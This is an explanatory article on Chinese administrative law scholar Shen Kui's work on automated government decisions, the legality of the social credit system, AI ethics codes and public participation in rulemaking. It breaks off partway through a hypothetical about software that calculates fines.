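# Shen Kui on automated administration, algorithms and digital government in China

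## Who Shen Kui is and what Chinese law says about automated decisions

Shen Kui (沈岿) is a professor of administrative law at Peking University Law School. Administrative law governs what government agencies may do to people and companies, what procedures they must follow, and what remedies are available when they get it wrong. Shen also writes on how government handles risk and on soft law, meaning norms such as guidelines, standards and codes that shape conduct although the state cannot enforce them as law. During his career, the Chinese state has moved much of its regulation and public service onto shared data, platforms and algorithms, a programme called digital government. Some of his work deals with algorithms directly, but more of it consists of general arguments about public power that bear on them.

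Shen entered Peking University as a law student in 1988 and stayed on to teach after finishing his doctorate in 1998, according to the law school's undated faculty page, *Professor Shen Kui, Constitutional and Administrative Law*. A July 2020 profile by ChinaFile, an online magazine about China, adds that he was vice dean of the law school from 2006 to 2014 and a Fulbright visiting scholar at the University of Pennsylvania in 2017 and 2018. It also lists him as president of the Soft Law Society, which belongs to the China Behavior Law Association, and executive chairman of the China Administrative Law Society's committee on government regulation. It gives no years for either office, so he may no longer hold them.

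### What automated administration is

Automated administration is government action in which a machine does part or all of the work an official used to do, from collecting evidence to issuing the decision. Shi Lidong (2022) gives nearly the same definition in *自动化行政中的人工干预机制* ("Mechanisms for human intervention in automated administration"), which uses policing as its case.

A traffic camera is the everyday example of an automated decision. When a car runs a red light, the camera photographs it, and a program reads the number plate and finds the owner in the vehicle register. Another program looks up the offence in a coded list and sends out the fine that the list prescribes. Zhang Qingbo's *数字赋能政府监管的法治风险及其因应* ("Rule-of-law risks of digitally enabled regulation", 2025) describes regulation in general as moving to this pattern, in which monitoring devices gather data, sharing systems pool it,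 and software produces the decision.

The machine's share of that chain varies, and Chinese writers usually grade it. Hu Minjie (2019), in *自动化行政的法律控制* ("The legal control of automated administration"), reports a scale by the legal scholar Ma Yanxin, which applies to the red light as follows.

| Grade | What happens after the car runs the light |
| --- | --- |
| Machine assistance | The camera supplies a photograph. An officer identifies the car, decides whether there was an offence and sets the fine. |
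| Partial automation | Software finds the owner and proposes a fine. An officer confirms or changes it. |
| Full automation without discretion | The rule fixes a single fine. Software applies it and issues the decision, and no official looks at the case. |
| Full automation with discretion | The rule allows a warning or a range of fines. Software weighs the circumstances, picks one and issues the decision. |

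Discretion here means the freedom the law gives an agency to choose whether and how to act in a particular case. It matters because a program applying a fixed rule is either right or wrong, while choosing from a range of penalties requires judgement about the particular driver and circumstances.

In practice, Chinese agencies have kept full automation to simple matters, according to Yu Lingyun's *数字政府的法治建构* ("Building the rule of law for digital government", 2022). Yu's example is Shenzhen's "instant approvals", where a system grants an application within moments. The conditions for these approvals contain no vague legal terms, and the agency must approve any applicant who meets them. For penalties that involve discretion, official policy has been more modest. Liu Xing's *行政裁量中的技术控制* ("Technical control in administrative discretion", 2022) cites a January 2019 State Council document that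 called for intelligent systems to assist officials in exercising discretion, and a 2021 environment ministry document that urged a gradual move to electronic discretion.

Yu is scornful of colleagues who theorise about machines exercising discretion on their own. He calls such work legal fairy tales because, he argues, no agency will hand over a decision it must still answer for. His doubts about the technology date from 2022 and are now dated. His argument about incentives holds up better, but an example in the same article counts against it. Traffic police carry a handheld device that lists numbered offences and their penalties. Officers cannot add an offence that is missing from the list, so they pick the nearest number. This counts as partial automation because an official takes part, but whoever wrote the list makes much of the choice.

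### The law as it stands in 2026

China's legislature has regulated administration mostly by type of act, with separate statutes on penalties, licensing and compulsory measures, alongside laws for particular sectors such as tax and land. Several laws therefore apply when a program issues a fine based on camera images, but none covers the whole process.

The camera comes under Article 41 of the Administrative Penalty Law, which the legislature revised in 2021. An agency may use electronic monitoring equipment to collect evidence of an offence where a law or administrative regulation provides for it. The equipment must first pass a legal and a technical review. It must also meet the relevant standards and stand in a reasonable place with a visible sign, and the agency must publish its location. The record must be true, clear, complete and accurate, and the agency cannot use it as evidence for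 a penalty unless it has checked that the record meets these requirements. The agency must promptly tell the person what offence it has recorded and make it easy to look up the record and respond. It may not directly or indirectly restrict the person's right to do so.

Nearly all of this concerns evidence and the chance to respond to it. Article 41 gives a driver good grounds to challenge a blurred photograph or a hidden camera. It neither authorises nor forbids the use of a program to impose a fine based on the photograph. The agency must check the record, but the article does not require a human to do so.

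The Personal Information Protection Law, also of 2021, regulates automated decisions more directly. Article 24 requires anyone who uses personal information to make automated decisions to keep the process transparent and the results fair. If such a decision has a major effect on a person's rights and interests, that person may demand an explanation and may refuse a decision made by automated means alone. Other parts of the article deal with price discrimination and targeted marketing, which are business matters, so it is not obvious that the article applies to a police department.

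Wang Xixin, a colleague of Shen's at Peking University, argues that Article 24 of the Personal Information Protection Law applies to government agencies. In *China*, a country report for the *Italian Journal of Public Law*, Wang Xixin (2026) notes that neither the constitution nor any national statute gives agencies an explicit general basis for automated decisions. No statute defines an "automated administrative decision" either, and only academics use the phrase. The closest provision he finds is Article 33 of the same law, which subjects state organs to the law's general rules when they process personal information, except where its section on state organs makes special provision. That section has no special rule for automated decision-making, so the general rule in Article 24 applies. An agency that decides by algorithm from personal information therefore owes people the same transparency,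 fairness, explanation and chance to refuse that a private company owes its customers.

Article 24 sets conditions on automated decisions by agencies, but it does not give agencies the power to make them. That power must come from elsewhere, and agencies have no general legal basis for it. Wang Xixin finds that the law neither expressly permits nor expressly prohibits agencies from automating decisions. He reports a general belief that agencies may partially automate their decisions, and notes that they already do. Chinese administrative lawyers disagree about whether full automation needs a statute of its own.

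The step from Article 33 to Article 24 is good statutory reasoning, but it applies to fewer cases than it first appears to. Wang Xixin observes that Article 24 does not define "automated decision-making", but Article 73 of the same law does, as the automatic analysis or assessment by a computer program of a person's habits, interests, or financial, health or credit condition, followed by a decision. That definition fits a credit score or a pandemic health code well, but it fits a red-light fine badly because the program assesses only a single act by the driver. A traffic department could therefore argue that its fines fall outside Article 24. The law also protects only natural persons, so a company that receives a fine from the same software cannot rely on it.

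No court has ruled on the point either. According to Wang Xixin, no citizen has yet sued the government over automated administrative decision-making. In a 2014 case from Zhengzhou that Hu cites, the plaintiff argued that the traffic cameras behind a penalty had never undergone the inspection that the Metrology Law requires, and that a Ministry of Public Security notice barred the use of uninspected equipment. This was a challenge to the evidence, of the kind Article 41 now governs, and did not raise the question of who or what may take the decision.

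In 2022, local authorities in Henan province turned people's COVID-19 health codes red, restricting their movement, because those people were planning to protest over a banking fraud. It is the best-known scandal in the field, but it never led to a lawsuit. A few low-ranking officials were demoted. Wang Xixin concludes that the Personal Information Protection Law looked more or less powerless against the state. The episode is weaker evidence about algorithms, because officials chose the targets and used the system to carry out their choice.

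The statutes are so thin partly because digital government grew out of instructions from one level of government to the next. Guangdong province announced a digital government programme in December 2017, other provinces followed, and the central government took it up in its plans in 2021. Yu classes most of these documents as internal rules, which tell agencies how to organise their work and have no direct effect on anyone outside. Enforcement software also seemed to need no new law, because it copied steps that officials already followed by hand. But an agency traditionally may not reduce anyone's rights or add to their duties without a basis in law, and this principle applies to a programme that began as office reorganisation as soon as it issues penalties.

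No AI statute had closed the gap by the autumn of 2026. Chen Bin (2026), in *专家学者探讨如何解决AI时代的法治难题* ("Experts discuss the legal problems of the AI era"), reported that at a forum on 20 September Li Shuguang, dean of Tianjin University's law school, called for faster work on an AI Basic Law. In early November, Cao Jingrui (2026), in *法治保障如何护航人工智能发展？* ("How can the rule of law safeguard AI development?"), reported that speakers at a Beijing seminar were still debating what AI legislation should contain. They talked mainly about companies' duties, liability and compliance costs. China's existing binding rules on algorithms, which cover recommendation systems (from 2022) and generative AI (from 2023), also concern services offered to the public. Wang Xixin's survey found that at the start of 2026 no national statute, whether a general administrative code or any other law, provided a general basis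 for automated decisions.

### Shen's writing on the subject

Shen writes directly about AI in *论软法的实施机制* ("On the mechanisms for implementing soft law") (Shen 2024), an article about why AI ethics codes are so often ignored. He begins by citing AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit group in Berlin and Zurich, which had collected more than 160 such codes by 2020 and found that only ten had any means of enforcement. He also cites an experiment at North Carolina State University in which 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers answered questions about ethical decisions in their work. There was no statistically significant difference between the answers of those told to use a professional code of ethics and the answers of those who had not seen it.

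Shen calls the result an "effectiveness deficit" and attributes it partly to vague wording, overlapping codes and the profits from ignoring them. He still sees a role for soft law, because legislation moves slowly and AI takes too many forms for uniform rules. He proposes supporting the codes with organisations charged with carrying them out, incentives for compliance, technical methods and benchmarks, and links to binding law.

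The codes Shen discusses are for people who research, build and use AI. Agency decisions are not his topic and appear only in one example, an algorithm in Arkansas that sharply cut the care available to patients with diabetes or cerebral palsy. Because the care came from a public programme, this was a case of automated administration, and a lawyer might ask what authorised the cuts and what reasons the patients received. Shen uses it as one of several illustrations of how varied the harms of AI are. Shen does not apply his argument to agencies himself, but it would also cover an agency that governed its own algorithms only by internal guidelines, since he argues that good principles alone tend not to change behaviour.

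He comes closer to government by data in his study of the social credit system, a set of schemes in which Chinese agencies record breaches of duty and impose restrictions based on those records. His other relevant texts are more general. In *自治、国家强制与软法* ("Autonomy, state coercion and soft law"), Shen (2023) redraws the boundary of soft law. He argues that many rules organisations make for themselves take effect because a higher legal norm authorises them, and so ultimately rest on state coercion, and that some norms are neither soft law nor hard law. The argument matters for digital government because digital government relies heavily on plans, guidance and technical standards whose legal status is unclear, though the article is not about them.

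In *Participatory Rulemaking in China Needs Even More Effort*, a short English essay from 2018, Shen doubts that revised rules on making regulations will guarantee the public an effective say. His article of the same year in the *Penn Asian Law Review* discusses administrative self-regulation, the limits that agencies place on their own power through internal rules. ChinaFile lists the article with his books on food safety and risk governance and on state compensation, the law on when the government must pay for harm its agencies have caused.

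## The legal limits Shen Kui sets: his study of the social credit system

Shen's *社会信用体系建设的法治之道* ("The Rule-of-Law Path for Building the Social Credit System") appeared in the fifth issue of *China Legal Science* (中国法学) for 2019. The State Council's 2014 planning outline for social credit covered the years to 2020, so Shen was writing near the end of the planned period and had hundreds of local rules to examine. He grants that the system does some good but thinks it has a "fatal" problem of legality.

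### A project named for honesty

The stated purpose of the 2014 outline is to raise honesty in government, commerce, social life and the courts. Shen sees a second purpose, to get people to obey the law. The outline puts traffic offences into citizens' integrity files and treats unlawful subcontracting as a breach of trust. Rules that took effect in Chongqing in 2018 covered every violation of labour law by an employer. Breaking a rule is different from breaking a promise, and few people would call a driver dishonest for running a red light. Shen argues that officials turned to reputation as an extra sanction because ordinary enforcement was failing.

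The government leads the project and works with private partners. Participation is formally voluntary, but many Chinese companies belong to the state and many associations depend on it, so encouragement easily becomes a requirement. The national railway company co-signed the rules that keep listed people off trains. Technology companies also have reason to join, since the work brings them contracts, subsidies and political goodwill.

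The project's slogan is "breach trust in one place, face restrictions everywhere" (一处失信，处处受限). Shen thinks it began as a figure of speech. When he searched a legal database in July 2019, he found it in 56 central documents and 621 local ones, up from 51 and 475 six months earlier. Agencies apply the slogan through joint punishment, in which one agency lists a person as untrustworthy and many agencies restrict that person on that basis. No statute defined a breach of trust. The State Council's 2016 guidance left the definition to whoever wrote the rules, and they often added a catch-all clause that let them extend the list of breaches later.

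### Five grounds of illegality

The first ground is law-based administration, which requires an agency to have a basis in a law, a regulation or a formal government rule before it cuts rights or adds duties. Shen applies this to trial measures that Jiangsu province issued in 2013. They barred people with "relatively serious" breaches from applying to the civil service for three years, and people with serious breaches outright. The Civil Servant Law of the time excluded people with criminal punishments, people dismissed from public posts, and anyone else whom a law excluded. The Jiangsu measures were an ordinary administrative document, so they could not add to that list. This is his clearest example because the two texts plainly conflict. He claims only that each penalty needs checking and that many would probably fail in this way.

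Shen's next limit is respect for human rights, in particular reputation, privacy and dignity. He examines the practice of publicly naming people as untrustworthy for offences that have little to do with honesty, such as a traffic violation or a failure to support a relative. The label damages their reputation and may be false. On privacy, the example is Jiangsu, which counted unpaid utility bills as a breach, although only the person concerned may consult or release information about such arrears. On dignity, Shen recalls a police rally in Shenzhen in 2006, where officers read out the names, birth dates and home towns of about a hundred sex workers and clients. He fears that publishing penalties online could have the same effect. He words this part cautiously, and shows what the rules would permit but does not document anyone they had harmed.

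The ban on improper connection forbids an agency from attaching a penalty or condition to a breach when the two have no relevant link. The state is far stronger than the people it governs, and they would have no protection if it could combine its powers as it liked. A policy of restrictions "everywhere" conflicts with this principle almost by definition.

A measure is proportionate if it has a legitimate aim, helps to achieve it, does the least harm of the measures that would work, and does no more harm than good. Shen accepts that joint punishment has a legitimate aim and that some penalties work, since some people have complied after being listed. But it is hard to show that a penalty is the least harmful way to reach an aim as abstract as making society more honest, and in many cases it plainly is not. Shen compares some of the broader penalties to firing a cannon at a mosquito, because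 they do more harm than good.

Fairness requires agencies to treat like cases alike. Because so many bodies write and apply the rules, the same conduct brings different penalties in different places. Shen adds that officials often treat large local taxpayers more leniently, though he cites no cases.

Applying all five principles together raises a logical difficulty, which Shen addresses in a footnote. Proportionality and improper connection limit the choices an agency makes within its lawful powers. A penalty with no legal basis is already unlawful, so there is no need to ask whether it is proportionate. He keeps the other principles because the legislature might later supply the missing basis, and an objection based only on statutory authorisation would then fail.

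### The recruits who refused to serve

Shen's fullest example concerns young men who refused military service after enlisting. Under the Military Service Law, a county government could already order them to serve and fine them. If they still refused, it could bar them from the civil service and, for two years, from leaving the country or entering further education. In late 2018 and early 2019, local authorities in Guizhou, Hainan and Hebei added other penalties, including a three-year ban on business registration, the loss of preferential credit, exclusion from hardship aid and subsidised housing, and a permanent note in the household register reading "refused military service". In another case, 25 provincial departments jointly punished 15 young men.

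Refusing military service has no evident bearing on whether someone may open a shop or needs subsidised housing, so these penalties make an improper connection. They are also disproportionate, because existing law already set graded penalties for the same conduct. On fairness, Shen compares Bijiang district in Guizhou, which excluded a recruit and his family from hardship aid and subsidised housing, with Chengmai county in Hainan, which did not do this to its recruit but put a permanent mark on his household register.

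Shen applies only these three principles to the recruits in detail. He mentions briefly that the added penalties also violate existing law. His Jiangsu argument applies here, because the Military Service Law lists the consequences of refusal and a local office cannot add to them by notice. The human rights ground also applies, although he does not make the connection. A permanent mark leaves a man no way to recover his reputation. The worst feature of the penalty is that the family in Bijiang lost access to aid although they had refused nothing, but Shen mentions them only as evidence of unequal treatment.

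### What the system can and cannot do

Shen explains why the system has any effect by distinguishing personal credit from institutional credit. His example of personal credit is Kong Yiji, a ruined scholar in a story by Lu Xun, who steals now and then but always pays his wine bill. The tavern keeper knows him and keeps serving him. A bank card is institutional credit, because a shopkeeper can accept it from a stranger. Social credit is also institutional. It suits a society where people move often and deal with others they will never meet, although Shen also likens it to the old punishment of tattooing criminals' faces.

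Shen reports figures in the system's favour. By February 2019 the courts had listed people for defying judgments 13.22 million times and kept people off flights 19.41 million times, and about 3.66 million people had met their obligations for fear of joint punishment. In Qingdao, 3,535 of the 3,538 urban management cases handled in the first seven months of 2018 ended in compliance. Many people complied, but without a comparison group it is unclear how many would have done so under ordinary enforcement.

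Shen then argues that an institutional record captures only part of a person's character. A blacklist would show Kong Yiji's thefts and probably cost him his credit at the tavern. A bad record is also hard to repair, since it follows people to places where nobody knows them. Scoring methods can be unfair in ways their designers did not foresee. Suining county in Jiangsu, for example, awarded points for charitable visits to welfare homes, and twenty times as many civil servants as ordinary residents earned them.

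Shen worries most about abuse. An agency with a monopoly on ratings can sell them, and companies will try to buy them. His example is the Tianjiayi chemical company in Jiangsu, where an explosion in March 2019 killed at least 78 people. The province had certified the company's credit management in 2014. Environmental officials had since penalised it six times, and national safety inspectors had found 13 hazards at the plant. Shen argues that if the direct regulators indulged such a company, a credit system run by the same government was unlikely to deter it. He also doubts that a government can rate itself, and he finds no evidence that the system's first five years made officials or courts noticeably more trustworthy.

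### Four remedies

Shen's first remedy is to narrow the policy's purpose before anyone writes more law. The system should aim to reduce major violations in fields such as food safety and pollution, along with serious dishonesty such as fraud. The government should stop treating every offence as a breach of trust and drop the "restrictions everywhere" slogan.

The second is to restrict who may create penalties. Private bodies keep considerable freedom to set their own, limited mainly by the need to respect privacy. For public bodies, Shen specifies which kind of legal document may introduce each penalty. In the table, "rules" means formal rules made by ministries and by provincial or city governments, which rank below laws and regulations.

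| Penalty | What may create it |
| --- | --- |
| Keeping a record, warning someone privately, supervising them more closely | Any official document within the issuing body's powers |
| Public criticism or publication of the record | Laws, regulations or rules |
| Exclusion from the civil service | A law only |
| Loss of social security | A law, or a document that a law authorises |
| Exclusion from a profession or licensed activity | A document of a rank that can create the licence |
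| Loss of public funds, public contracts, government preferences or honours | Laws, regulations or rules, or a document they authorise |
| Limits on travel, holidays and choice of hotel | A law, or a document that a law authorises |

The third remedy is to hold credit rules to general legal principles, so that a new statute cannot legalise a bad practice. The danger is illustrated by the 2018 revision of the Civil Servant Law, which bars from the civil service anyone "listed according to law" as a target of joint punishment. If "law" here means a statute, the clause had no effect, because no statute yet specified who should be listed. If a Supreme People's Court document is enough, the court can in effect decide who may become a civil servant, a decision Shen reserves for the legislature. Shen mentions due process only here, in a list of principles, and not as one of his five grounds.

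Shen thinks the last remedy, review and redress, may be the hardest. The State Council's 2016 guidance already let people complain, have errors corrected and sue, but those channels deal mainly with mistakes in applying the rules, and Shen objects mainly to the rules themselves. He asks who could effectively correct a law or administrative regulation that imposed unlawful penalties, or a credit rule made by the Supreme People's Court, and he has no answer.

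### How far the argument reaches algorithms

Shen's study does not discuss decisions made by software. Much of the system he studied was also less automated than its reputation suggests. *China's Social Credit System in 2021*, by MERICS, a Berlin research institute on China, found that the system's "data-driven" work could mean anything from uploading spreadsheets to big data analysis.

The blacklists nevertheless involve real automation. Zuo (2024), in *Automated law enforcement*, interviewed officials, judges and company staff in Shanghai in April 2021. A judge decides to list a debtor who has defied a judgment. Simple code then shares the entry with other bodies, and booking systems and station gates block the debtor. The process uses little machine learning. Credit scores are a separate branch, and apart from some local experiments a low score cannot put anyone on a blacklist.

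Shen's rules on who may create a penalty apply just as well to this kind of automation. A travel ban without a legal basis is unlawful whether a clerk or a ticketing system enforces it. His proportionality argument arguably becomes stronger, though he does not say so, because whether a penalty is needed depends on the individual case, which automated enforcement does not take into account. Zuo imagines a single mother on the list who needs to fly to her child in hospital. She can challenge the listing before the court that made it, and then before a higher court, but the ban stays in force in the meantime and nobody at the airport can lift it. Two court administrators complained to Zuo that local judges could not adjust the restrictions because the Supreme People's Court's system in Beijing controlled them. Cheung and Chen, in *From Datafication to Data State*, also count the "semi-automated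 imposition of disproportionate punishment" among the system's inherent defects.

Shen's argument applies less easily to scoring. If a model grades a company badly, his principles limit what an agency may do with the grade, but they hardly address whether the model's weights are sound, whether the affected person may see them, or whether an official must review the result. He comes closest in his remarks on Suining's points, which he presents as a doubt about effectiveness rather than a ground of illegality. Wang Xiuzhe (2021), in *大数据背景下社会信用体系建构中的政府角色重新定位* ("Repositioning the government's role in building the social credit system in the age of big data"), quotes Shen's finding of illegality and adds that pooling information strengthens the government and weakens individuals' rights over their own information, a point Shen left out.

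### The case for the system

The most developed legal defence comes from Wang Wei, a professor at the Central Party School. In *公共信用的正当性基础与合法性补强* ("The legitimacy of public credit and the repair of its legality"), Wang Wei (2021) rejects the sharp line between breaking the law and breaking trust. He argues that honesty means acting in line with a standard, which may be a contract but may also be a law, because other people reasonably expect everyone to follow the law. He does not want every offence on a credit record. In his view, ordinary law should deal with an offence first, and credit law should add a second response where one is needed, much as a bank may report a default after contract law has dealt with the debt.

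Wang Wei's comparison with banking is weaker than it looks. A default helps a lender predict whether a borrower will repay, but it is much less clear what refusing military service predicts about someone who wants to open a shop. Wang also points out that by the end of 2020, 35 laws and 42 administrative regulations contained credit clauses. Those clauses support his case on statutory authorisation, but Shen had already warned that legislation could give the system formal legality without making its penalties fair.

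Shen and Wang Wei hold similar views of the system's defects. Wang concedes that blacklists have multiplied, that the standards for punishment are too loose and that agencies rely on low-ranking documents. He concludes that a national statute should repair the system. He objects to critics who would reject it outright because of these faults, though Shen does not do so.

Shen's colleague Chun Peng disputes the history, arguing in *Building a High-Trust Society* (2024) that the system has been a trust-building project from the start and has gradually carried out a plan from the early 2000s. If Peng is right, Shen may be wrong to treat honesty as largely a label. Shen's legal objections would still hold, since a penalty needs a legal basis whatever the intention behind it.

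### What later rules changed

Other critics made similar points. Caixin Global's *China Urgently Needs Standardized Punishments for Credit Violations* (2019) called for a national law to stop local authorities from interfering arbitrarily with citizens' rights. Von Blomberg and Ahl review the Chinese legal literature in *Debating the Legality of Social Credit Measures in China* (2024) and see signs that recent legislation responds to scholars' criticism. It is therefore reasonable to connect the later rules with the debate, but not to credit them to Shen alone.

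The central government first responded in December 2020, when the State Council's General Office issued guiding opinions telling agencies to act lawfully, protect rights, use restraint and work from published lists. According to Wang Wei, the office also required a legal basis for any penalty that reduced rights or added duties, but it accepted central policy documents as a basis, as well as laws and regulations. That would not have satisfied Shen, whose first objection was to penalties created by policy documents.

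A draft Social Credit System Construction Law, which the government released for public comment in 2022, would have gone further on blacklists. It would have required every blacklist to have a direct basis in a law or regulation. Before listing someone, an agency would have to explain its reasons and hold a hearing if the person asked for one, though this would not apply to people listed because of a court judgment. Anyone could challenge an entry, and the body holding the information would have to check it within 20 working days of flagging the dispute.

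The draft was weak on Shen's other points. It defined a breach of trust as dishonest conduct that a state organ lawfully identifies as such, which is nearly circular. Its chapter on penalties did not require any link between the penalty and the breach. People could sue over a penalty, but the draft created no new way to challenge the rule it was based on.

In March 2025, the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued opinions that closed the gap left by the 2020 opinions. A penalty that reduces rights or adds duties must now rest on a law, an administrative regulation or a local regulation, and a central policy document is no longer enough. A county office's notice, like those against the recruits, would not meet this test. But a policy document can still extend blacklisting to new fields, and the 2025 opinions add four, including real estate and the internet. They also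 let local regulations create penalties that Shen would reserve for national law. Because the opinions are themselves a policy document, they bind officials through the chain of command but give an affected person little to rely on in court.

Agencies also face tighter limits on what they may record. The National Development and Reform Commission's *关于《全国公共信用信息基础目录（2025 年版）》的说明* ("Note on the National Basic Catalogue of Public Credit Information, 2025 edition") lists 13 categories of information and bars anything else from credit records unless a law, regulation or central policy document provides otherwise.

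The statute has stalled. The government promised to speed it up in its *2024—2025 年社会信用体系建设行动计划* ("Action plan for building the social credit system, 2024–2025"), but NPC Observer's page tracking the bill, *Social Credit System Development Law*, still listed it as not enacted in January 2026. The national legislature's work plan for 2026, as amended in April, does not include it, even among the bills in preparation.

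Scoring is meanwhile expanding under the *Implementation Plan for Establishing a Comprehensive Evaluation System for Enterprise Credit Status* (2026), which the State Council's General Office issued in March. Government departments are to grade companies from A to D at least once a year and publish the rules they use. A company can object to its grade only to the department that gave it. Departments will use industry grades to decide how closely to supervise a company, which Shen's table allows under any official document. They will also consult these grades when awarding subsidies, but by his table a company should not lose a subsidy over its grade unless a law, a regulation or a formal rule provides for it.

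## Shen Kui on procedure, reasons and accountability

When a department hears objections to the credit grades it gave, it is judging its own mistakes. Shen has written a good deal about such arrangements, in which those who hold power also set and enforce its limits. His examples are mostly ethics codes, internal rules and the procedures for making regulations.

### What makes a voluntary code work

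Shen's 2024 article on AI ethics codes explains when people follow unenforceable rules, which is useful here because agencies write many such rules for themselves. The article does not discuss what notice, hearing or explanation an agency owes a person when it decides by algorithm, or who is liable if the decision is wrong.

Shen first separates whether people ought to follow a norm from whether they do. People have reason to follow a soft-law norm if it does not conflict with binding law and roughly matches what the community thinks good. They have more reason if its author has authority and consulted others in drafting it. But following a code usually costs something, and a company that follows it may lose business to one that does not.

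Some of his reasons why AI codes fail are specific to the industry. For example, techniques that protect privacy may depend on large data sets that companies gathered by invading it, though Shen admits that there is little data on how common this is. He also blames a kind of fatalism, because most of the codes describe AI as an unstoppable and hugely beneficial force to which people can only adapt. He borrows the German sociologist Ulrich Beck's comparison of ethics in modern society to a bicycle brake on an intercontinental aircraft.

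Shen sees some value in the codes. Google has reported every year on how it applies the AI principles it adopted in 2018. He notes that no neutral party has fully assessed those reports, but publishing them at least exposes the company to criticism. His better evidence comes from narrow tools, which give developers concrete instructions that a principle such as "fairness" lacks. For example, a team led by the AI researcher Timnit Gebru designed a standard data sheet for recording what a training data set contains, how its makers collected it and what they meant it for. Microsoft, Google and IBM began trying it out internally.

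Most of the article is about what could make the codes work. Shen wants organisations that keep pressing for compliance, and he trusts independent watchdogs and research teams more than governments or companies, because a government may go easy on an industry it wants to promote and a company may want only the good reputation. A company's own ethics staff may also lack independence. His example is Google's dismissal of Gebru in 2020, which he attributes to her paper criticising large language models.

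Public criticism can also push companies to comply, but Shen says this requires a free press, consumers who care whether a product meets the code, and a compliant product that they can buy. Employees and others with a stake can apply pressure more directly. He cites the American screenwriters who struck for 148 days in 2023, partly over AI, and won an agreement on its use.

Shen lists certification, favourable ratings, research funding and lighter regulation as rewards. He considers purchasing the most direct reward, especially if government buyers make compliance a condition of the contract. Binding law can also help. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can treat a company's failure to keep a public promise about AI ethics as an unfair or deceptive practice.

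Shen does not ask how these methods would work on a government agency, and several would work badly. Consumer pressure would fail because a driver who objects to the traffic police's software has no alternative to the traffic police. Lighter regulation would not reward an agency that is itself the regulator. Purchasing transfers best, since an agency buying a system could require the supplier to provide test results and a record of each calculation, if the agency wanted them.

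### Why agencies limit themselves

Agencies sometimes want limits on themselves. In *Administrative "Self-Regulation" and the Rule of Administrative Law in China*, Shen (2018) uses "self-regulation" to mean supervision down the administrative hierarchy, as opposed to control by the legislature or the courts. He discusses three kinds that have become important since the late 1990s: procedures for making rules; "filing and check", in which officials within the government review documents that other officials have issued; and internal criteria for exercising discretion.

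Shen attributes this restraint to pressure on the government to appear democratically legitimate and to the demands of running a bureaucracy. This explanation is more believable because neither depends on officials being unusually virtuous. It also implies that the restraint will weaken where those pressures weaken.

Shen takes self-regulation seriously largely because outside controls are weak. The National People's Congress, the national legislature, meets in full for about twelve days a year, and its Standing Committee meets for three to five days every two months. Many deputies have no legal training and only loose ties to the people they represent. Agencies usually write the first drafts of the laws that will govern them. Shen adds, from his experience as an adviser, that agencies increasingly invite legislators and scholars to discuss these drafts, possibly because early talks help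 an agency get what it wants later.

Legislative reform has been slow. The legislature took 25 years to revise the 1989 Administrative Litigation Law, which lets people sue agencies, even though its faults had long been obvious. A general Administrative Procedure Law entered the legislative plan in 2003, was dropped in 2008 and returned in 2013, listed among bills not yet ready for consideration. Such a law would be the natural place for a general duty to explain decisions, including automated ones.

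Courts review individual administrative actions, mostly for legality in a narrow sense, and China's constitution has no due process clause. But Shen finds that judges have in some cases imposed procedural duties that no statute spelled out. In 2006 a Shanghai appeal court held that a housing authority must give the valuation report to the owner or tenant of a house due for demolition, in time for them to object and ask for a new valuation. In another case an agency annulled a licence without notifying the holder, hearing its side or giving reasons. The licensing statute set out no procedure for annulment, but the court derived one from the statute's general provisions on openness, fairness and the right to be heard.

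The demolition case bears more closely on automated administration, though Shen does not draw the comparison. A valuation, like the output of a scoring program, is a technical finding that can largely settle the outcome. If the owner must see the valuation in time to contest it, a person affected by a program's output has a good argument for seeing that output too. The ruling gives less support to a demand to see the model itself. The two rulings show what a willing court can do, but most courts may do less.

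Shen's conclusion is blunt. He doubts that self-regulation can prevent "administrative tyranny" unless political and judicial reforms strengthen the legislature and the courts.

### Comments that nobody has to answer

Rulemaking is a good test of self-regulation because the government opened its own procedures to the public. In December 2017 the State Council revised two regulations on how the executive makes regulations and formal rules. People can now propose subjects for the annual rulemaking plan and comment on published drafts. Some may get another chance to comment when the government's legal office reviews the final draft.

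In his essay for The Regulatory Review, Shen objects that rulemakers still have no duty to answer public comments, so outsiders cannot tell what effect the comments had, and the rulemaker may ignore all of them. He relies on the text of the rules and does not examine how particular agencies behaved. *Notice the Comment?* (2022), a working paper from George Washington University, collected Chinese government responses in a data set covering more than a thousand consultations, which shows that some rulemakers do reply and that replying is at least feasible.

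Shen proposes that the rulemaker answer every comment if a draft attracts only a few. If it attracts hundreds or thousands, the rulemaker should group them by topic and answer the main points. The reply should summarise what people said, state whether the rulemaker agrees and why, and identify the provisions that changed as a result. Jamie Horsley, in *China Implements More Participatory Rulemaking Under Communist Party* (2018), also regrets that rulemakers have no such duty. She points out that agencies must already write an explanation of each draft for their superiors, so a public one would take little extra work.

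A duty to reply would have limited effect unless someone enforced it, and Shen finds that the courts are poorly placed to do so. A person can challenge a rule in court only after an agency has applied it to them, by suing over that decision and asking the court to review the rule as well. This can be too late, because if a new rule requires labels on a product, shops may stop selling the old stock at once, and the manufacturer loses money before any agency has made a decision it could challenge.

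Shen thinks the standard of review is the bigger obstacle. Courts consider whether a rule contradicts a higher legal norm, not whether it is arbitrary or disproportionate, or whether its author ignored a serious objection. People can also petition the national legislature's Standing Committee, the State Council or a provincial government about certain rules, but those bodies apply much the same test. A rule could therefore be lawful even if its author disregarded every sensible comment.

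For the time being, Shen puts some hope in the administrative hierarchy. A 2004 State Council outline urged rulemakers to explore ways of explaining how they had heard and used public opinion. It was not legally binding, but he credits it with "great power" in advancing lawful government. He is probably right, since officials have reason to heed the State Council whether or not its documents bind them. But the hierarchy can also spread bad policy, as when the social credit slogan that Shen attacked spread through hundreds of central and local documents.

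The COVID-19 outbreak raised the opposite problem of local officials doing too little. In *The Delayed Response in Wuhan Reveals Legal Holes* (2020), Shen asks why the law failed to make them act quickly, and he partly blames the public health and emergency laws for the delay. No authoritative investigation existed when he wrote in April 2020, so he pieced events together from the press and social media. These sources are adequate to show that the response was slow, but they are thin evidence of why particular officials waited. His reliance on them also shows how much outsiders depended on fragmentary information about what their government had done.

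He returned to the subject with the American scholar Jacques deLisle in *Lessons from China's Response to COVID-19* (deLisle and Shen 2020). They are guarded about the prospects for reform, pointing to the structure of Chinese government, the difficulty of carrying out policies, and the regime's reluctance to pass more liberal laws that would make the party-state more accountable. The reforms that Shen calls for in his article on self-regulation would face the same reluctance.

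### An agency's rules for calculating fines

Shen does not discuss software that calculates fines, so applying his arguments to it requires inference. Suppose the law allows a fine of between 100,000 and 1 million yuan for an illegal discharge into a river. A city's environment bureau writes internal criteria that assign weights to the size and duration of the discharge and the factory's earlier offences. A program applies the weights and produces a figure, which an official signs.

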